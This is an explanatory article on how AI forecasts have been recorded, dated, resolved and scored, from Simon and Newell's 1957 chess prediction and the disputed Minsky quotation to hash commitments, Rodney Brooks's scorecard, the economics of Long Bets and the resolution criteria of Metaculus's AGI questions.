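# How AI timeline and capability predictions have been scored, revised and reinterpreted

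## What an AI prediction is and the steps from statement to verdict

An AI prediction is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or what effects it will have, by some future time. Researchers have made such claims since the field began in the 1950s. Company leaders now make them in interviews, experts give them in surveys, and members of the public enter them on forecasting websites such as Metaculus. Many of the predicted dates have passed. To check those predictions, someone first has to establish what the forecaster said and what would have counted as success.

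The accuracy of these forecasts matters because people act on them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, have in mind users in government, investment, research funding and the leadership of AI laboratories. They also find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to test anyone's calibration, so these users have little evidence on how far to trust the forecasters. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reviewed the early record for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether past over-optimism was a reason to discount the dates then being forecast. A later critic, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, alleges that Open Philanthropy still held bad timelines and that these guided its funding, though the critic posted the charge partly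 to invite refutation. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls watching people devote their careers to the idea that AI would be enormously important, and wrongly thinking it a poor bet.

### The forms a prediction takes

The simplest AI prediction is a statement that a machine will do a certain thing by a certain year. A forecaster who is less sure can give a probability, such as a 30% chance that an AI system passes a certain exam before 2029. Or the forecaster can predict a number, such as the best system's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) on a given day. Metaculus has both yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer is a date or a quantity. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy cites a count of 152 resolved AI questions on the site, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 of the other kind.

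Some forecasters instead write a scenario, a story that gives dates for a series of events, each leading to the next. A scenario is hard to mark right or wrong as a whole because some of its events may happen on time while others never happen.

A forecaster can also give a probability distribution over dates, dividing 100% of probability among the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. The mathematician I. J. Good came close to this in 1959. He guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, provided that it came within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not.

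A distribution is awkward to repeat in conversation, so people boil it down to one year, and there are two common ways to do that. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for some milestone:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 14% | 44% |
| 2030 | 10% | 54% |
| 2031 | 8% | 62% |
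| 2032 | 6% | 68% |
| Later or never | 32%, with no single year above 5% | |

The mode, or modal forecast, is 2028, the single most likely year. The median forecast is 2030, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that a forecaster who gives a date with 50% confidence is about as likely to be too early as too late. The median falls after the mode here because the distribution is lopsided, since the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be delayed for decades.

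The gap matters once the dates start to pass. If a newspaper reports that this forecaster "expects" the milestone in 2028, and 2028 ends without it, readers will think the forecast has failed, even though the forecaster had put a 70% chance on the milestone not arriving by then.

### Six steps and a chess game

Six steps lead from a statement to a fair verdict on it. *Recording* means fixing the exact words and the date. *Criteria* are the written conditions for judging the prediction, ideally set in advance. *Resolution* means deciding whether the event has happened. *Scoring* turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. In *revision*, forecasters replace an old date with a new one. In *reinterpretation*, the forecaster or someone else reads the old words differently after the deadline. One famous early forecast had problems at nearly every step.

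On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first AI programs, wrote the address together and published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contained four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. The first was that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competition. The second was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and the third was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

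The record is good, better than for most old forecasts, but sources disagree on the date. Counted from the talk, the ten years ended in November 1967. AGIRecord, a present-day online ledger of AI predictions, counts from the printed article and gets 1968. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection that places the forecast in 1956, in an inaugural address as the society's president. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an e-mail exchange with a computer scientist who wanted the source, Simon traces the forecast to a 1957 meeting and its printing in 1958.

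Simon and Newell set no criteria beyond the exception about the rules. This must have seemed harmless for chess, since a world championship is about as definite as a predicted event can be, and far more definite than "important" theorems or music of "considerable" value. A definition can move a predicted date by decades. In a recent survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, though the two sound nearly the same.

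The prediction was easy to resolve at its deadline. The best programs of 1968 were well below master strength, as AGIRecord notes, and no computer held a major championship, so the prediction had not come true.

Then, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the strongest human player, by 3½ games to 2½. Even then, it was not quite clear whether the prediction had come true, thirty years late. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post from that year, says only that the event had "arguably" happened, since no major chess organization recognized the match as being for the world championship. Crocker (1997), in a reply, wanted to wait a few more years because IBM had built the machine to beat one man, and it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for a title match. Nobody in 1957 had needed to specify whether the computer had to hold the title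 or only beat the champion.

Simon and Newell stated no probability, so a reader can only mark their forecast right or wrong. If they had said 60%, they would have received a better score when the forecast failed than a forecaster who said 95%.

There is no record that they revised the forecast, though others did revise theirs. In 1962, Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines, with an explosive effect on science. Muehlhauser reports that in 1970 Good's date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was "c. 1994 ± 10". Over those eight years, Good's best guess moved sixteen years later, although the name and definition of what he was predicting also changed.

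The chess player David Levy had to revise his forecast in favour of computers. According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, Levy speculated in about 1973 that no program would earn the title of International Master before the turn of the century, and thought that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979, after a hard match against a program, he was certain that a computer would be world champion "in due course". This second forecast was better than the first, but it gave no date. Deep Blue beat the world champion with more than two years of the century left.

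### Wrong, or right but late?

AGIRecord lists the chess forecast as incorrect. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry, says that Simon was off by a factor of four, since it took forty years instead of ten, but that he correctly anticipated what computers would become. In the 1998 e-mail, Simon himself called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that, in the same position, "I would make them again, and for the same reasons."

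Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, attributes the factor of four to a 1994 interview in the magazine *Omni*, in which Simon reportedly said that all the predictions had come true except the one about chess. But the match against Deep Blue did not take place until 1997, so either Simon was forecasting again and got the year exactly right, or Langlois has confused two occasions. The factor of four also makes the miss sound smaller than "about three decades", the figure in the New York Times (2001) obituary of Simon, which wrongly says the match took place "last year".

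These people agree about the facts but disagree about which part of the sentence was the forecast. Simon and Newell were wrong if it was the deadline, but right if it was the claim that a machine could do this at all, which plenty of people doubted. Anyone who had planned for a computer champion in 1967 would have planned badly, though a student choosing a field in 1957 would have done well to listen. The wording supports both readings because it combines the claim and the deadline without indicating which mattered more. The verdict "right but late" needs care, because it can be given to any prediction that comes true after its deadline, however far off the date was.

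Whether Simon and Newell were right for the right reasons is a separate question. Their optimism rested on heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to search a problem selectively. Their own chess program of the 1950s tried to play as people do, and it played badly. Simon admitted in Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, an *Omni* interview, that a ten-year-old beat it. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, but Simon did not accept that its win was a victory for the opposite approach. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Simon and Munakata argue that the machine's speed had only doubled since it lost to Kasparov the year before, enough to look ahead by a fraction of one extra move, and that most of the improvement must have come from chess knowledge. This is a reasonable argument about what changed between the two matches, but it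 gives weaker support to the 1957 forecast, since the same article grants that the machine's basic strategy was never meant to imitate a human.

### Two quotations that need checking

The text of the chess forecast is reliable, but the texts of two other predictions from the period, which people quote just as often, are less so.

Sources disagree about the deadline for Simon's prediction that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that ..." AGIRecord dates the sentence to 1965, citing Simon (1965), *The shape of automation for men and management*, and therefore counts the twenty years to 1985. American Heritage (2001) has Simon promising the machines "by 1985", a year that does not appear in his sentence. Muehlhauser, who went back to the original texts, dates the sentence to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

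The five years make no difference to the verdict, as no such machine existed in 1980 or in 1985. The surrounding paragraph might, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. This seems too generous, because comparative advantage concerns what each party does *relatively* best, so people can keep a job even where machines would do it better. Langlois illustrates this with an example from another of Simon's 1960 papers, in which computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, so a firm employs fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. In that paper, too, Simon expected machines to be technically able to take over "any and all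 human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years. So the context softens the forecast about jobs but not the one about capability. The famous sentence, quoted alone, leaves out the forecast about jobs, and Langlois finds that what Simon wrote in the other paper about the division of labor holds up remarkably well.

The other quotation may not be genuine. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that *Life* magazine published that November. Darrach quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". According to Darrach, other researchers thought this was a little optimistic and asked for fifteen years.

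Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser collects the evidence. Two histories of the field report that Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. He also said that the robot had never performed for Darrach, although Darrach describes watching it push a block off a platform. The article also misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

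That is a weak source, but its weakness doesn't settle the matter. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky did say startling things. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recalls that a former associate advised him in 1993 to ask Minsky whether he meant a remark, and not to use it unless Minsky said it three times.

AGIRecord nevertheless lists the *Life* quotation as a failed prediction with a deadline of 1978, and its entry doesn't mention the denial. It could instead have used a forecast that nobody disputes Minsky made. In his own 1967 book, he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". That forecast was also far too early on any ordinary reading of "a generation".

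## How predictions are recorded and dated

Nobody knows for certain whether Minsky made his most famous prediction, and sources give two different dates for Simon's. A record of the exact words, who said or wrote them, and on what day would have settled both questions. A good record also includes the deadline and the probability, if the forecaster gave them, and every later edit, so that a forecaster can't secretly rewrite a wrong prediction to make it look right.

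People keep such records in at least six ways, and each way loses something.

| Device | What it keeps well | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Web archive | The words on a page on the day of the copy | Anything that changed before the first copy |
| Personal log | The author's own wording, dates and comments | Predictions the author decided not to log |
| Forecasting platform | Every update, with its time and probability | Views on questions that nobody posted |
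| Public wager | The terms, the two parties and the judge | The exact probability, and the views of people who won't bet |
| Survey panel | Many people's answers to the same question at the same time | Changes of mind between surveys |
| Third-party ledger | Claims whose authors kept no record | Context, and the claims the keeper passed over |

An archived web page shows what the page said when it was copied. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known claims about AI, takes the quotation from a university magazine article of December 2022, in a copy archived in July 2026. The copy is good evidence of what the article said in 2026, but the reader has to trust the magazine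 for what Hinton said in 2016. That probably does no harm here, but Minsky's quotation in *Life* could be sourced to an archived magazine article in the same way.

A comment in the forum thread *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure* argues that an ordinary dated post is often enough to show when something was written, provided readers trust the site not to backdate posts. It also warns that some sites don't show when an author last edited a post.

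Metaculus stores the whole distribution behind a numerical forecast, so outsiders can go back to it with new questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* did this and found that when forecasters had expected too much progress, the true value was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile, a large miss, than between the 10th and the 50th. A record of medians alone would not have shown this. Metaculus also ran an earlier series of AI questions on a separate subdomain and never published them on the main site, so a count of the main site would miss the 34 of them that have resolved.

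A panel survey puts the same questions to a fixed group of people and keeps their bad forecasts along with the good ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the same set of outcomes. The organizers recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and the respondents were rather junior and had fairly short timelines, so even a complete record of their forecasts can't be taken as a record of what experts thought. Some panels stay useful for years. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a large tournament on existential risk, in which some questions can't be scored until 2030.

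### Sealing a forecast

Forecasters sometimes want credit later for a prediction they don't want to reveal yet. In January 2011, Quirinus_Quirrell, a user of the forum LessWrong, had a prediction but wasn't ready to raise its subject. The user wanted to be able to show later that it had not been "just obvious in hindsight", so they posted a string of forty letters and digits instead of the prediction itself. George reprints the post in *Sealed Predictions* as an early example of this method.

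The string was a hash. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, a single changed comma gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to work back from the string to the text. A forecaster can use this to make what cryptographers call a commitment:

1. Write out the forecast in full, with the name, deadline, probability and criteria.
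2. Add a long random string to the end and save the file.
3. Compute the hash of the whole file.
4. Publish the hash somewhere with a date that other people will trust.
5. When the time comes, publish the file, so that anyone can compute its hash and compare.

The random string stops people from guessing the forecast from its hash. Without it, if the forecast is a short sentence that names a year for AGI, a reader can instantly hash a hundred versions, one for each year of the century, and see which one matches. With 128 random bits at the end, each version has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible endings, far too many to try.

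The 2011 post used the hash function SHA-1, and researchers have since learned to build pairs of files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest forecaster could prepare two opposite forecasts with the same hash and reveal whichever came true. Newer functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

*Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files* describes two ways to date a hash. One is a central timestamping service, which people have to trust. The other is the Bitcoin blockchain, a public list of transactions that thousands of computers copy, so that nobody can easily add a backdated entry. Writing every hash into Bitcoin separately would be expensive. *Timestamping through the Singularity* explains how a service called OpenTimestamps avoids this by using a Merkle tree. The service joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash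 is left, and writes only that one into Bitcoin. For 90,000 hashes, this takes 17 rounds. To prove the date of a forecast later, its author must keep the forecast and a small file containing about 17 hashes and the position of the Bitcoin entry.

Mathematicians did something similar in February 2026, when *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posted ten research questions as a test for AI systems and kept the answers encrypted. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, the group had already uploaded the encrypted proofs, which were due to unlock just before midnight on 13 February. Encryption has a practical advantage over a hash because the encrypted file contains the answer and needs only the key to open it, whereas someone who publishes a hash and then loses the text has nothing to reveal.

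A commitment proves that the text existed by the date of the timestamp, but not that the author believed it or sealed nothing else. Someone could seal ten forecasts for the arrival of AGI, each naming a different year from 2026 to 2035, and later open only the one that turned out right. Its hash would match and its timestamp would be genuine, so the forecaster would appear unusually accurate.

A forecaster who commits to secret predictions can number the commitments in one public series and promise to reveal every prediction by a set day, so that readers can count any unrevealed one as a miss. The forecaster could still keep a second series under another name. Forecasters who don't need secrecy do better to publish the plain text, because readers can then point out vague wording while there is still time to fix it.

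### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps one of the longest-running personal logs of predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most carry one of three labels. NET means "no earlier than" a given year, BY means by that year, and NIML means "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

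Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says that he has left the predictions and their original comments unchanged, and that he changes only a separate column of updates. After eight years, he judges that the predictions held up "pretty well", though he was "a little too optimistic". Many readers in 2018 had thought he was very pessimistic.

Brooks published his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), in the middle of the year. In it, he drops the long tables from future reviews and settles seven predictions before their dates. He scores six as correct, including one that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. He concedes that he was too optimistic in the seventh, that tourists would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open, five of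 them labelled NIML ("not in my lifetime").

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction comes true if the event happens at any time on or after the given date, or never happens. Brooks now considers his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036 because he labelled them NET. His successful NET predictions show that he was right to resist the hype of 2018, but they are much weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen. His BY predictions are a harder test of that because they fail if the event comes late.

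Brooks has left the text of his old predictions in place, so readers can check how he scores them. His 2018 table predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that thing. A strict scorer could reject that score because language models are deep learning, as he explains in his January scorecard. In a smaller slip, his 2026 comment gives 2032 as the deadline for his forecast that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area, but the table gives 2031.

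Brooks has also changed his scoring rules. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant without human help. He now counts services even if remote staff can step in, which makes his prediction easier to prove wrong. But in 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but actually depend on people behind the scenes, and he wants to count his predictions as accurate in those cases. Brooks has founded several robot companies and knows the subject well, but he scores his own predictions.

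### A 48% record and a 20% record

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its authors grade them in the following edition. State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed on a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved. The authors say they never edit the wording after publication, and they print a reason with every verdict.

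The score depends considerably on how partials are counted. It is 48% with full hits alone and 57% with half credit for partials. An older summary of the first 59 predictions reported "66% with partial credit", but that figure requires counting every partial as a full hit. Half credit would bring it down to 59%. Partials are more common in the newest batch than in any earlier one, with two hits, five partials and three misses.

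The authors blame the misses mostly on timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. They still count it as a miss because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is stricter than the "right but late" verdict Simon's admirers gave him. The site's highlights page, *The Calls We Got Right*, is less strict and includes a prediction about opposition to data centers that the authors had graded as a partial.

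AI Forecast Ledger grades other people's claims. By its 4 September 2026 issue, it had settled 5 of 11 forecasts, with one hit and four misses, a 20% hit rate. The hit was an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists and three forecasts with 2025 deadlines: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Each entry has a grading rule, archived sources and a dated list of changes. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, also check verdicts "blind".

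This system is elaborate for eleven claims, and it doesn't prevent every problem. The August issue based its verdict on radiologists on a count of US radiologists, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. By September the main figure was a *projection* that supply would grow by 25.7% between 2023 and 2055, which is worse evidence about a deadline in 2021, though the list of changes does record the switch. The August issue also had a twelfth forecast, still pending, that AI agents would earn revenue, which the September list omits. Permanent numbers would have been better, because the later entries moved up, and the claim about agents in the workforce was No. 8 in late August but No. 7 in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) by October.

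A hit rate depends on which predictions are recorded, so the two percentages don't show that the State of AI Report forecast more than twice as well as the people in the ledger. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right might make 80 cautious predictions, with an 80% chance each, and 20 startling ones, with a 20% chance each. About 68 of the 100 would come true. The hit rate would be about 20% on a website that logs only the startling predictions and about 80% on a highlights page of the cautious ones.

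AI Forecast Ledger aims to log "the loudest public predictions", and claims often become loud by being extreme. Predictions with short deadlines are settled first, so its 20% success rate does not yet cover claims for 2027 and later. Only five predictions have been settled, and changing one verdict from wrong to right would double the rate. The State of AI Report chooses its own predictions, limits them to those it can check within a year, and says it prefers unlikely events to safe ones. It attaches no probabilities, so its 48% success rate could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how unlikely the events were. Readers can now vote on the open forecasts on the site, which could provide a comparison.

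Brooks's log is also selective. In 2018 he nearly included a prediction that Bitcoin, then trading at around $14,000, would fall to $200, but he left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. That was sensible, and it means his record covers only subjects on which he trusted his own judgment.

Other ledgers omit parts of the forecasts they collect. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this "False", as it would a forecast made with certainty. One of the 56 predictions that AI Prophecy Index tracks from three writers on AI is that no major laboratory has committed a set share of its resources to alignment work. The index scores it as holding, although it described the present when its author said it. For Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, the index lists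 the revised forecast that AI will manage software tasks of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. The entry mentions her original forecast of 24 hours, but if the index grades only the revised one, the original will not count in her record. World Monitor, a forecasting site, promised to keep original numbers but admitted in October 2026 that it had scored some forecasts on later probabilities.

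*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. It states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, a practice others could copy.

### Why few people bet on distant dates

A public bet ought to make a good record, since both sides have a reason to get the wording right. The best-known registry is Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation opened in 2002. Its co-founder Kevin Kelly told Business Insider that the idea came from a 1995 bet about the state of the world in 2020. To register a prediction, a person pays $50 and publishes an argument for it. A challenger can then turn it into a bet. Bets are always at even odds, run for at least two years, and require at least $200 from each side. The foundation judges the result, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving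 Opportunity* says the site "never really caught on", partly because it was almost unusable for years.

The terms also deter people, because the foundation invests the stakes and keeps half the returns. *Long Term Bets* calculates that, with returns of about 6% a year, this amounts to a fee of 41% of the final pot after 30 years. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) examines how sure a bettor must be before a bet does more for charity than putting the money into a charitable fund today.

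Suppose that each side puts in $200 and the money grows *G*-fold by the end. The foundation takes half the earnings, or 200(*G* − 1), and the winner's charity gets the remaining 200(*G* + 1). Without the bet, the charity would have had 200*G* for certain, so the bet is worth making only if the chance of winning is above *G*/(*G* + 1). At 6% annual growth, that threshold is 53% for a two-year bet, 64% for ten years and 85% for thirty. The same threshold applies to both sides, so a thirty-year bet makes sense for both only if one thinks the event is at least 85% likely and the other thinks it is at most 15% likely.

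This ignores the $50 and assumes that the foundation invests as well as the outside fund would. If the stakes earned only 3%, a rough guess in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, even someone certain of winning a thirty-year bet would do better to decline it. *Long Term Bets* suggests that a trusted friend could hold the money and pass all of it on. The break-even chance of winning would then be 50% for a bet of any length, but after thirty years the friend may be harder to locate than a foundation.

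Winning a bet about very powerful AI may also be worth little, whatever the fees. Someone who bets that AI will destroy civilization by 2040 cannot collect if it does, and if AI makes everybody rich, the money won by betting on that will hardly matter. People who expect drastic change therefore have little reason to bet on it, even if they are sincere, so a registry of wagers will underrepresent them.

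The two sides can reverse the payments. The skeptic pays $100 now, and the pessimist pays back $200 in ten years if the world is still here. This gives the pessimist money while it is still useful. But it is also a loan at about 7% a year, and a pessimist who would otherwise borrow at 10% might accept it without believing in the catastrophe. The skeptic also has to trust the pessimist to save for a repayment that the pessimist doesn't expect to make.

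## How resolution criteria are written

A sealed forecast or registered bet preserves a prediction's wording, but that wording can still be too vague to judge. The State of AI Report closed its October 2026 edition with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it in a year's time, since the report doesn't define AGI. Under the report's rules, a prediction with several conditions comes true only if all of them are met, but this one has no conditions.

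Other forecasters define AGI before predicting when it will arrive. Lee compares the State of AI Report with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). LEAP counts an AI as AGI if it outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The panel's median date is 2050. Some of the 23-year gap between the two forecasts must be real disagreement about AI, but nobody can tell how much without knowing what the report means by AGI.

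### Turning an idea into a question

Suppose someone wants to ask whether AI will be able to do office work by the end of 2027. Nobody can observe that directly, so the question writer picks a measurable stand-in, such as a score of 90% on a benchmark of office tasks. The writer then names a source for the score (such as the benchmark's official leaderboard), an exact deadline, and a person or committee to judge disputes. The writer should also decide what happens if the source disappears. The judge might use the last archived copy, accept a comparable source or cancel the question.

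Resolution criteria based on a benchmark score need to specify the setup, because the same model can get very different scores in two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with the standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and carries its notes forward. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. A question about whether an AI would reach 90% on this benchmark could defensibly be resolved either way if it didn't specify the harness.

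Traders may also distrust the people chosen to judge the outcome. The creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, promised to resolve it as "yes" if industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader refused to bet on those terms, saying that "industry experts" are biased, and wanted a definition instead.

Question writers can avoid defining AGI by asking what a company will say about it. One Metaculus question was whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved as "no". But a company's statements can also be vague. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who personally believes that the company has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. A question about whether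 OpenAI claims to have AGI would have to specify whether Brockman's personal belief counts.

An AI may satisfy even clear criteria without having the ability that the writer had in mind. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from late 2025, raises this problem with measuring the share of code that AI writes. AI was then probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet Anthropic's employees estimated that it sped them up by only 20 to 40%. So a forecast that AI will write most code can come true even if AI increases engineers' output much less than the forecast suggests.

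Conversely, a question can stay open after AI has gained the relevant ability, because nobody has run the required test or because one of the conditions has little to do with the idea behind the question. A well-known Metaculus question about AGI increasingly looks like an example.

### "Weakly general AI", condition by condition

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a Metaculus question posted on 18 January 2020, requires a single unified system that meets four conditions. To count as unified, the system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in a game. Its developers can either demonstrate that it meets these requirements or credibly state that it could.

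Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which leaves an Atari game as the only condition not yet met. His tally is too generous, given how specific the conditions are.

The Turing test condition requires a system to pass the kind of test that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges exchanged text messages with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. No program ever won the silver award, and the contest last ran in 2019, so forecasters have to imagine what its judges would have accepted. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. But those judges were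 students and paid volunteers, and Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is harder. A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), rates this as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike an exam, it lets judges look for whatever a particular system does badly.

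A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The condition is a score of at least 90% on a robust set of these schemas, such as Winogrande. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original schemas and 78% on Winogrande, and GPT-4 was still slightly below 90% on Winogrande in 2023. Newer models have almost certainly met the condition, but later than Mollick's tally suggests.

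The system must reach the 75th percentile in mathematics on the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant scoring 600 out of 800, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. The system must also have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Companies train their models on much of the public web, which includes many old SAT papers, and they don't publish a list of what they used. An outsider therefore can't confirm that any leading model qualifies, although nobody doubts that AI can do this mathematics.

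The fourth condition is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984. The player needs long sequences of correct moves to earn any points, which makes the game hard for programs that learn from rewards. The system must learn the game from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. In 2018 OpenAI had a specialized program that sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of practice, and it could not have taken an exam. Mollick still counted this condition as unmet.

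The obstacle may now be that nobody has tried. ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, so it can learn some unfamiliar games very efficiently. This evidence is indirect, since those puzzles don't require the split-second timing of an Atari game. People could also disagree about what "learn" means for a language model that has read dozens of walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge before first playing it.

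Mollick's three passes come from three different models, but the question requires a single system. A current model could probably repeat all three, but somebody would have to run the whole set of tests on it, and no company gains much from mastering a 1984 video game. A developer could also meet the requirement by training one language model further on schemas, SAT problems and the game until it passed everything, even though the model might be no more general than before.

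The question was still open in the second half of 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus was then 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. In mid-2025 the median had been 7 February 2027, so it moved almost seven months later even though AI progressed very rapidly in that time. One explanation is that forecasters now have little doubt that AI could pass the tests, but doubt that anyone will soon run them and rule on the results.

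### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question, which omits the word "weakly" and has harder conditions.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Text-only Turing test of the Loebner Silver type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Exams | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | On MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject |
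| Practical task | Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a complicated model car from instructions |
| Programming | None | 90% at the first attempt on APPS, a set of coding problems |
| Median, late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median, second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median date for the stricter question came forward by about two and a half years between the two copies of the page, while the median for the weaker question moved by six weeks. This makes sense if the stricter question still depends mostly on what AI can do.

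A highly capable AI could fail these conditions. Researchers who rechecked MMLU in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined, so an AI that knows virology well could miss the 75% minimum because the answer key is wrong. The model car condition requires a robot, so a purely digital AI would fail it even if it outperformed every living scientist.

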